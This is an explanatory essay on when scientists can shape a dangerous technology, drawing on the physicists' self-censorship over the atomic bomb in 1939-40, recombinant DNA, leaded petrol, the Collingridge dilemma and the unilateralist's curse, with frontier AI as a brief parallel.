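# Whether scientists can influence a dangerous technology before it is deployed, or only after

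## The question, and the stages between an idea and its use

Scientists who work on a new technology are often the first to see that it could do great harm. Some have responded by keeping results secret, refusing to take part, writing to presidents, signing petitions, pausing their own experiments or drafting safety rules for their field. People disagree about how much, and when, such acts can change the course of a technology. Some hold that scientists have the most influence before governments and companies commit to building the technology, while others hold that nobody outside the field listens until it works.

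Much of the evidence comes from two episodes. Between 1933 and 1945, a few physicists foresaw the atomic bomb, tried to keep it from Germany, helped the United States build it, and then tried to influence how the government used it. From 1971, biologists who were learning to join DNA from different organisms paused some of their experiments and wrote rules for the rest. People who build the most capable AI models now face the same question.

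### Why people disagree

The main argument for early influence is that at the start a handful of people hold the relevant knowledge, their experiments are cheap, and no institution has committed itself to the result. Later there are budgets, deadlines and officials whose reputations depend on finishing. In March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, the undersecretary of war asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the US bomb project, whether anyone was flinching from using the weapon. According to Groves's record of the talk, quoted in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), he warned that backing out would make a "complete mess", especially of the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but would not remove "the necessity for going ahead".

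That is good evidence that commitment hardens managers' attitudes, but not that scientists could have stopped the bomb earlier. Stopping it would have required the people who knew enough to agree among themselves, and nobody else to be close to making the same discoveries.

The experience of Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first saw how an atomic bomb might work, supports the opposite argument. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he had expected the experimental evidence of March 1939 to easily win support for uranium research, but it did not. At a meeting in Washington that October, the Army's representative told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States did any experiments on whether a chain reaction was possible in natural uranium between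 the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. However, Szilard was asking for money to go ahead, not for anyone to hold back. The indifference he met left the physicists free to decide for themselves what to measure and publish.

The same idea appeared in a grimmer form five years later. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, a short official biography, describes a letter of January 1944 in which Szilard urged the government's chief science administrator to speed up work on the bomb, because unless it was used in the current war, the public would not grasp its power or make the sacrifices peace required. By July 1945 Szilard had come to oppose its immediate use and was collecting signatures. The physicist Edward Teller declined to help. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that the only hope was to put the facts before the people, and that for this purpose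 "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

Some physicists have said that they considered the consequences of their work only after it had succeeded. Hans Bethe, a senior theorist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, testified at a 1954 security hearing that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb dropped on Japan (transcript edited by Polenberg, 2002, as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, told the same hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it after they have succeeded. But scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were debating the consequences from 1944. Byers attributes the difference to Los Alamos being under time pressure, while Chicago had largely solved its problems and had time to talk.

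So "nobody listens until it works" combines separate claims about officials with money, the public and the scientists, and any of them could be true without the others. The evidence about statesmen is mixed as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Zaidi and Dafoe, two researchers in that literature, found that proposals that would normally look naive were seriously considered between 1944 and 1951 because of the bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of crisis. That period starts too early to fit a strict "only after", since the Danish physicist Niels Bohr put his plan for international control to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, before any bomb had exploded.

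Both sides may be right, since scientists may have the most control over a technology while outsiders ignore it, and the most power to persuade once outsiders have seen it work. Early control has another drawback, because a technology is easiest to change when its effects are least known. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma.

### Fission, recombinant DNA and frontier AI

Nuclear fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle, can split in two, releasing energy and about two new neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, which release neutrons in turn, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction. If every split causes two more, the number of splits doubles at each step and grows by a factor of more than 10²⁰ after 67 steps. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives roughly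 this scale for a useful release of energy. In a bomb, the whole process takes about a millionth of a second, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Trinity Site*.

A nuclear reactor keeps the chain reaction steady. It contains a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. A bomb lets the reaction grow uncontrolled, which requires one of two rare materials: uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which forms inside a reactor. Chemical methods can separate plutonium from uranium, but not uranium-235 from the rest of natural uranium. The industrial plants that separated uranium-235 by other means took about 60 percent of the US project's budget.

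Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Some enzymes cut DNA at specific short sequences, and others join the cut ends. Scientists commonly insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the gene, and under the right conditions it also makes the protein that the gene encodes, such as human insulin. Biologists in the early 1970s worried that a bacterium able to live in the human gut might carry something harmful out of the laboratory, such as genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals.

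Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work to build their successors. Hatz uses the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers use large numbers of specialised chips to adjust the weights little by little until the model predicts text and other data well, and they train it further on tasks and on ratings of its answers. They do not write its abilities line by line, and they learn much of what it can do only by testing it. A company may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or it may publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the company cannot take back.

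### The stages and their dates

Six stages lie between the thought of a technology and its general possession.

| Stage | What happens | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone sees how the technology might work | 1933 | By 1971 |
| Evidence of feasibility | Experiments make success look possible | 1939 | 1972 |
| Commitment | A government or company spends on a large scale | 1942 | From 1976 |
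| Demonstration | Someone proves for the first time that it works | 16 July 1945 | 1973 |
| Deployment | Someone first uses it for its purpose outside tests | 6 August 1945 | 1982 |
| Spread | Others acquire it | From 1949 | Laboratories in the 1970s, companies in the 1980s |

The idea behind the atomic bomb came before anyone had found an element that would make it work. Szilard recalls in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* that he was crossing a London street in 1933 when he realized that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. (The Department of Energy dates this to September, but Atomic Archive quotes Szilard as saying October.) The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 but did little with it. According to Ord, nobody else had it until 1939.

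Then the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in uranium. Within about a week of the news becoming public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had each independently thought of the chain reaction. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium for a neutron source. On 3 March, he and his colleague Walter Zinn looked for the extra neutrons at Columbia University and saw them within an afternoon. This was evidence but not yet a demonstration, since nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. In May 1939 a physicist in Paris published an estimate of 44 tons. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb made with fairly pure uranium-235 might need "a pound or two".

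The United States committed to the bomb in steps during 1942. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, Roosevelt approved production of the bomb on 19 January, and the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August. On 28 December, less than four weeks after Fermi's team in Chicago had run the first sustained chain reaction, Roosevelt approved what became an investment of more than $2 billion, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Ord dates the change to September, when Groves took charge, and the spending supports that date, at about $15 million in the three years before and $1.8 billion in the three years after. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed some 125,000 people. Scientific work took only 8 percent of the money, but scientists still mattered because very few physicists had the required ability, and no budget could have produced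 more before the war ended.

Scientists from Los Alamos exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945, with the force of 21,000 tons of TNT. The flash from this explosion, the Trinity test, was visible 160 miles away, according to Grant (2020), in *The Trinity test*. The Army had prepared a cover story that an ammunition magazine had blown up, with no loss of life. In a memorandum two days later Groves (1945), in *The Blind Saw the Light*, told the secretary of war that the Office of Censorship had helped keep newspapers to that story, apart from brief local reports by eyewitnesses. The government disclosed the real cause only after 6 August, when an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Most Americans learned that such a weapon existed from the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), issued sixteen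 hours after the bombing.

The Trinity test convinced only insiders. For everyone else, the bomb's first demonstration was also its first use, although some project scientists had proposed showing it over uninhabited land first. This makes the bomb the hard case, because a public that responds only to proof had no time to respond before the bomb was used. Rival governments also learned from Hiroshima. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme at once and tested a bomb in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

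Even for insiders, it is hard to fix the date when the bomb was proved to work. Los Alamos never tested the uranium design at full scale before Hiroshima, because its scientists were so sure of it. Byers writes that physicists had little doubt in 1944 that the bombs would work, whereas Oppenheimer said afterwards that on the morning of the Trinity test one could still reasonably expect some part to fail. Scientists on the project had many months to think about the consequences before deployment if confidence was enough to make them do so, but 21 days if they needed to see the explosion first.

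Recombinant DNA passed through the stages in a different order. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed in a 1973 paper that bacteria would copy DNA joined in a test tube. Large commercial investment began in 1976 with Boyer's company Genentech, and US regulators approved the first medicine, human insulin from bacteria, in 1982. A biologist who waited for the method to work before objecting still had nine years before deployment, and about three before companies had much money at stake. The deadline for objecting before a technology works is therefore different from the deadline for objecting before anyone is committed to it, and with the bomb the commitment came first.

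Frontier AI goes through the stages repeatedly. Companies commit money to the next model while the public is using the last one, so the deployment of one model is also evidence that a stronger one is feasible. Acting "before deployment" therefore has to mean acting before a particular model or ability is deployed.

### What counts as influence

Scientists influence a technology to the extent that their actions change what would otherwise have happened to it. They can work hard or foresee a danger and still have little influence. If Fermi had never thought of a chain reaction, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer would have had the idea within days. Other insights were harder to replace. Scientists in the American programme worked for two years without considering a fast-neutron bomb, until British colleagues explained why slow neutrons would produce only a fizzle, and those in the German programme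 seem never to have considered one.

Ord acknowledges that nobody can observe how events would have gone if people had acted differently. As a partial remedy, he suggests comparing a country where somebody acted with one where nobody did, which is possible because all five major powers in the war attempted a bomb. The comparison is rough because the countries also differed in money, uranium and exposure to invasion.

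Scientists can influence a technology's timing, its direction, its use and the rules that govern it. Timing is how soon a stage arrives. Spying by the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others is often estimated to have brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. Direction is the choice of what to build. All five powers began work on reactors for research or power before they knew that a reactor would also make material for bombs. Use covers the target, the occasion and any warning, and it can remain undecided long after commitment. In May 1943, the committee overseeing the bomb project still thought the best target would be a concentration of Japanese ships. Rules are the laws, treaties and guidelines that bind later work, such as the safety guidelines for recombinant DNA that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976.

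An act can change one of these without changing the others. If scientists delay a bomb by a year and the same government then drops it on the same city, they have changed its timing but not its use. Influence can also do harm. Ord credits the atomic scientists with foresight and some notable successes, but doubts that their efforts did good overall.

Scientists have used, or could use, these forms of action:

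- They can practise self-censorship, which means keeping results unpublished without any legal compulsion.
- They can press a government to start a programme of its own, usually for fear that an enemy already has one.
- They can refuse to join a project, or leave it.
- Those inside a project can advise officials on whether and how to use what they are building.
- They can gather signatures, on a confidential petition or on an open letter.
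- A field can agree on a moratorium, a temporary halt to a defined class of experiments or developments.
- Its practitioners can draft their own safety rules, which is self-governance even when a government enforces them.
- AI developers can hold back a finished model, or set conditions that it must meet before release.
- Once the public knows about a technology, scientists can testify, campaign and lobby for laws.

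## Why early control is possible but poorly informed

In 1908 a government could fairly easily have changed the design of cars or the rules for driving them. But nobody could foresee what cars would do to the air or to social life. By the time the effects were obvious, cars had become hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge used this example in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He called the problem the dilemma of control, and later writers called it the Collingridge dilemma.

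### Collingridge's argument

Collingridge began with two conditions. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Later they know the effects, but control has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, notes that Collingridge never set this out as a formal argument, and supplies one that runs roughly as follows:

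1. Anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its effects early or react to them as they appear.
2. Early prediction fails, because nobody can foresee the effects reliably.
3. Late reaction fails, because the developed technology has become rigid.
4. So attempts at control fail either way.

Collingridge objected to prediction because he thought a technology's development depends on "a whole bundle of unknown factors". People who decide early cannot even list everything that might happen, so he rejected methods that weigh each possible outcome by its probability.

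His main explanation for rigidity was entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw further causes from his work. Competitors may all try to improve the same design instead of looking for another. Experts attached to a technology shield it from criticism. Large projects take years to build, tie up a lot of capital and need special infrastructure, which makes mistakes slow and expensive to undo.

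Croy's conclusion is stronger than Collingridge's claim that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible". Collingridge's wording allows for some attempts to succeed.

### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless, so he looked for ways to keep later changes cheap. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct at low cost. They can do this by keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few large ones. When nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs. He accepted that flexibility is expensive, partly because small units lose economies of scale.

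Croy objects that a person who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Choosing the more reversible path therefore requires some of the forecasting that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy also thinks that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, warn that Collingridge's criteria, taken seriously, could stop people developing new technologies at all. Croy proposes only that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct.

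The atomic bomb project shows that keeping several methods open does not make a project easier to stop. According to Ord, the Americans repeatedly pursued every known route to a bomb in parallel, which made the project more likely to succeed even if some routes failed.

### What people can foresee

Scientists can sometimes predict a technology's dangers well enough to justify acting early. In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped its new engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe the warnings that followed. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets and seriously threaten public health. By the time of a conference in 1925, about a dozen workers who made the additive had died. At the conference, Yandell Henderson,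 a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

Henderson had foreseen both the harm and the entrenchment, and an alternative, ethanol, was available. Early control failed for lack of power rather than knowledge. Ethanol was likely to be much less profitable, and for decades nearly all the research on leaded petrol came from industry or from scientists it sponsored. Late control did work, but very slowly. The United States and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years after the warnings. Children's blood lead levels then fell quickly, although much of the lead is still in the soil.

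Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that this pattern is common. A new technology often does harm in familiar ways, because its fuel, materials and waste obey known chemistry. Regulators usually start late and then catch up. Parson argues that risks are harder to manage when the harm arises in a new way, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that gases called CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. They are also harder to manage when the effects depend mostly on how people choose to use a technology, or when one name covers many different capabilities, as he thinks "artificial intelligence" does.

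Parson also thinks research is easier to control than products already on the market. Public funders can attach conditions to grants, and the researchers in a field tend to know one another. He counts the early recombinant DNA work among the successes, but concedes that when nobody can estimate a risk, a good outcome may just be luck.

A weapon is meant to do harm, so people can know its main effect from the start. The physicists could not foresee whether a bomb was practical or how much it would cost. When British scientists wrote the MAUD report in July 1941, four years before Hiroshima, they understood the bomb's destructive power far better than its cost. Ord compares the report's estimates with what happened. The report predicted an explosion equal to about 3,600 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released roughly four times as much. It estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium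 bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that he pictured outsiders, such as politicians, imposing control. But researchers also help shape a technology, and they may understand a danger years before any official has heard of it.

### A toy model of timing

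A simple model shows how the best moment to act depends on how fast people learn and how fast they commit. Its numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real technology. Let *t* run from 0, when someone has the idea, to 1, when the technology is fully entrenched. Suppose that knowledge of the effects grows as *t*, and freedom to change the technology falls as 1 − *t*. Control needs both, so multiply them:

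*C*(*t*) = *t*(1 − *t*)

At the start there is complete freedom and no knowledge, and at the end the reverse is true. Control is freedom multiplied by knowledge, so it is zero at both points and peaks at 0.25 halfway between them.

Suppose instead that money is committed early, so that freedom falls as (1 − *t*)³ and only an eighth of it is left by the halfway point. Control becomes *t*(1 − *t*)³. Its slope is (1 − *t*)²(1 − 4*t*), so control peaks at *t* = 1/4, at about 0.105. People in this field should act when they know only a quarter of what they will eventually know, and even then they have less than half as much control as in the slower field. If they wait until the halfway point, control falls to about 0.063.

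The best time to act also depends on how much people know at the start. If they know half of the effects then and learn the rest steadily, the best time is immediately.

| Case | Knowledge | Freedom | Best time to act | Control at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual commitment | *t* | 1 − *t* | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Early commitment | *t* | (1 − *t*)³ | 1/4 | 0.105 |
| Half the effects known at the start | (1 + *t*)/2 | 1 − *t* | 0 | 0.5 |

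In practice, commitment doesn't grow so smoothly. Large-scale spending on the bomb began abruptly in September 1942, more than halfway through the period between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. When freedom to change course holds steady and then collapses, the best time to act is just before the collapse. By that measure, the best time to influence the American bomb was the summer of 1942, and anyone who waited for the Trinity test was almost three years late. But unspent money is a crude measure of freedom, since fear of a German bomb limited what people were willing to consider long before the budget did.

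The model also leaves out the possibility that society can regain the freedom to control a technology. Leaded petrol was more entrenched in 1970 than in 1925, but governments found it easier to act against because independent scientists had by then produced their own evidence.

### Would someone else do it anyway?

A scientist who acts early and is right about the danger may still change nothing if others soon do the same work. Otto Frisch gave this reason for continuing after he and Peierls worked out how little uranium a bomb might need. In a passage Ord quotes, Frisch explained that there was a war on, that "the idea was reasonably obvious", and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. He was at least partly wrong, since the German project seems to have missed the fast-neutron bomb he and Peierls had in mind.

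The chain reaction gives a better test, because people had the idea both before and after the discovery of fission. By Ord's account, two people had it in the six years before the news of fission and three more within about a week afterwards, so the rate rose several hundredfold. The count is rough, since it would miss anyone who had the idea and told nobody. Still, a physicist who kept quiet about the idea in 1935 might have kept it rare for years, but by February 1939 silence could have delayed its spread by only days.

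If one scientist had withheld the idea of a plutonium bomb, others could also have easily supplied it once the groundwork was public. Scientists reached the idea in the United States in May 1940, in Germany that July and in Britain early in 1941, each time before anyone in that country had isolated plutonium. The Soviet Union, however, learned of it only through spies, in 1943.

Other steps took far longer than their difficulty would suggest. Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 without realizing it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the correct explanation that year, but physicists and chemists everywhere missed it for four years. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, concluded that it would not work as a moderator, and never found their mistake. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium-235. After the war, small groups made centrifuges work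 with fairly minor changes, and the machines proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

A scientist is therefore easier to replace when the others lack only one public fact, since many of them will draw the same conclusion once they have it. But if the others wrongly believe they have settled a question, they have no reason to look again, and the person who knows better may be hard to replace. Ord thinks that many individuals may have changed the date of a working bomb by up to a year or more, though he says his list of them is subjective and probably favours people whose actions were easy to observe.

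The argument that others will do the work anyway also does not account for scientists stopping together. If any one of five scientists stopped, the other four might carry on, but that does not mean the work would continue if all five stopped.

### When delay is worth having

If replacement is certain but takes time, all a scientist can gain is delay. That can still matter, for several reasons.

The harm from a technology can build up year by year. In the mid-1970s, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air of the United States and Europe. Introducing leaded petrol a year later would have spared people a year of exposure, even if nothing else had changed.

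Delay can also push a technology past a deadline. The Americans wanted a bomb in time to affect the war, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that they would have had one in time without British help. The war ended nine days after Hiroshima, so a delay of some months might have meant that nobody used the bomb in that war. It might also have prolonged the fighting, because it is unclear whether Japan would have surrendered without the bomb.

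Otherwise, the value of a delay depends on what people do during it. In the early-commitment version of the toy model, if spending stops at *t* = 1/4 and people keep studying the effects until their knowledge rises from 0.25 to 0.5, control doubles from about 0.105 to 0.21. If they stop studying too, control is still about 0.105 when spending resumes.

A delay can also do harm if it binds only the people who are worried. If the physicists in Britain and America had slowed down while those in Germany kept working, they would have raised the chance of the outcome they feared most. They did not know how far behind the German project was.

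### Influence as a chain of probabilities

Most of what scientists can do, apart from controlling their own work, depends on persuading someone else. A warning changes the outcome only if it arrives, if it moves the person who decides, and if that person's decision makes a difference. The probability of success is:

P(arrives) × P(moves the decider, if it arrives) × P(changes the outcome, if the decider is moved)

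Suppose a petition has a 50 percent chance of reaching a president, a 10 percent chance of persuading the president if it does, and a 60 percent chance of changing events if the president is persuaded. Its overall chance of changing events is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3 percent. A courier who was certain to deliver it would double that to 6 percent. Each later probability must assume that the earlier steps succeeded, because an aide who agrees to pass on a warning may work for a president who is already inclined to listen.

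Attempts have failed at each of these points. Szilard's petition of July 1945 never reached President Truman. Bohr's plan for international control reached Roosevelt and, by Ord's account, convinced him, but Churchill rejected it. New York State banned leaded petrol after the workers' deaths, but its use still spread across the country and then the world.

A scientist deciding whether to publish a result does not have to reach or persuade anyone, so the first two probabilities are 1. Success then depends entirely on whether someone else publishes the same result.

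## Withholding results: the physicists' self-censorship, 1934 to 1940

Szilard saw early that his own silence would not be enough, so he tried to persuade everyone who might publish to agree on what to hold back. His colleagues rejected the idea in 1935 and came close to accepting it in the spring of 1939. By the summer of 1940, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission.

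### A secret patent and a first proposal

In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction. A patent normally makes an invention public, but British law allowed inventors to assign weapons patents to the Crown, which could keep them secret. Szilard assigned his to the Admiralty in 1936. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes the patent as an attempt to control how others used the idea. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted to interest British officials and get money for experiments. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that technical and security staff were bound to look closely at a military patent. The officials agreed to keep the patent secret but did not pay for any research.

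They had good reason to be unimpressed, because Szilard assumed in his patent that some element would release extra neutrons when a neutron struck it, but did not know which element or by what process. Nobody had recognised fission yet. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and warns that the patent looks far-sighted only if one ignores the many parts that were wrong.

In 1935 Szilard proposed a more ambitious plan to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with one another. Szilard expected people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". This was close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

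Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's plan. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. They suspected he wanted the patent for money. They also believed secrecy would damage science by shielding results from open criticism. Szilard could easily keep the idea quiet himself, but he had no evidence to persuade anyone else.

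### The cables of spring 1939

Otto Hahn published the discovery of fission almost immediately, although the Nazi government worried him. When the news reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Fermi to help keep further work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a splitting uranium nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

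On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if the physicists in New York agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own work on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. The French had good reason to think that Szilard was acting alone and that Fermi would publish before them if they waited. No cable came, and in mid-March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

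The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They finished writing up their work on 15 March, as German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent their papers the next day to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Three days later Szilard and Teller urged Fermi to withhold them. Fermi considered publication a basic duty of science, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to hold the papers.

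Then they learned of the French paper. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number, which was how many neutrons each fission released. He also thought that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs. Fermi left the decision to George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the group.

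While Pegram considered the question, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, drafted a telegram to Weisskopf's friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot-Curie. On 31 March they proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who discovered what and when. The journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

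Support for the plan grew quickly. Two prominent British physicists promised to help, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington that had detected some neutrons from uranium agreed to withhold future papers. Bohr, who was visiting America, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep it secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to comply. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office, so he could put any newcomer to the subject in touch with the others. The French were now the main group that had not agreed.

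### Why Joliot-Curie refused

Joliot-Curie's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, since the American press had reported the Washington group's finding of neutrons in February. Szilard answered that those neutrons were harmless. They came out of the radioactive fragments seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. The team cabled back that Joliot-Curie's opinion was "to publish now".

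According to the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the French apparently refused to withhold their results because a letter had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart used the surviving telegrams and interviews, and found other reasons as well. A news agency had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Washington one, so the French may have felt that they had already lost credit by waiting. They wanted to develop nuclear power and thought they would struggle to raise money if others published first. Joliot-Curie also believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists.

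The French also doubted that the plan would work. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and the French could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to it. Even if every laboratory did, copies of the withheld papers would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood why chain reactions mattered. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

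The danger also did not seem urgent. Joliot-Curie's team were thinking of bombs made from tons of natural uranium, which they correctly judged impractical. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found that the possibility of an atomic bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939, but that nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build one, if anybody did.

The French and Fermi both overestimated the competition. They believed that physicists everywhere were looking for the neutrons from fission, but Weart counts only two groups, the French and the one at Columbia. He may have missed people who kept quiet. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat made the same discovery in 1939 and at first told nobody, according to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

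### What the April paper set off

The French paper, published in *Nature* on 22 April 1939, put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but either figure was enough to make a chain reaction look realistic. By then Pegram had concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers too.

In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and two Hamburg scientists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote separately to the War Office. German officials held a secret meeting about fission on 29 April, a week after the paper came out. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson warned the government and began experiments with uranium. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet scientists to write to their academy.

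Weart concludes that Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success" but "failed disastrously". Germany responded so quickly that the paper very probably determined when its programme began. Germany might still have started one without the paper, because German physicists knew about fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves.

However, if Joliot-Curie had agreed in April, the physicists would have had to keep their promise for only five months. When war broke out in September, scientists in France and Britain stopped publishing anything of military interest, and their laboratories were closed to outsiders.

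Keeping the neutron count secret might have delayed the Allied bomb programme as well as the German one. Thomson's work in Britain also followed from the French paper, and the Americans later became convinced that a bomb was practical because of British calculations.

### The unilateralist's curse

Szilard needed every group to agree, because any one of them could end the secrecy alone. Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, somebody will probably take it even if most of them judge it harmful. Such steps therefore happen too often, even when all of these people want what is best for everyone.

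Suppose *N* physicists each hold a result whose true value to the world, if published, is *V*. It is a dangerous result, so *V* is negative. Each physicist estimates the value with some random error, and publishes if the estimate comes out positive. If *p* is the probability that one physicist makes this mistake, the probability that at least one of them does is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each group independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing, the probability that the result gets out is 27 percent with 3 groups, 65 percent with 10, and over 99 percent with 50. This can happen even if the physicists are neither selfish nor careless and their average judgement is excellent, because the most optimistic of them decides whether the result is published.

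Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position act alone less often than their own judgement suggests. They can share their reasoning, hold a vote or defer to an institution. If they cannot communicate, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where each person's estimate has a typical error of 1, each of two people should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1.

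Fermi followed something like the voting rule when he gave way to the majority in March 1939. But the vote covered only Columbia, and the French had no part in it.

The formula also leaves out two things that mattered in 1939. First, it treats the groups' decisions as independent, but each group was watching the others. A physicist who expects a rival to publish has little reason to wait, so one group's doubts can spread to the rest. Second, it assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest because they wanted to publish their own discoveries. Fear of losing credit can break an agreement even if everyone agrees about the danger, but it is easier to remove than a disagreement about the danger.

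### How American physicists agreed in 1940

The war stopped journals in Britain, France and Germany from publishing fission research, but American and Soviet physicists kept publishing. Szilard hoped that the government committee on uranium, which Roosevelt had set up after a letter from Einstein, would act on this. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, since they had not yet made their names. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary, but the government itself did nothing.

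Szilard had begun by withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating that a reactor of uranium and carbon would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it until Szilard gave permission. He also used the paper to put pressure on Washington, and later recalled that Einstein wrote that it would be published in due course if the government took no interest. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

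Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found the absorption low enough for graphite, a form of carbon, to be a promising moderator. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi thought the request absurd and lost his temper. This time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied.

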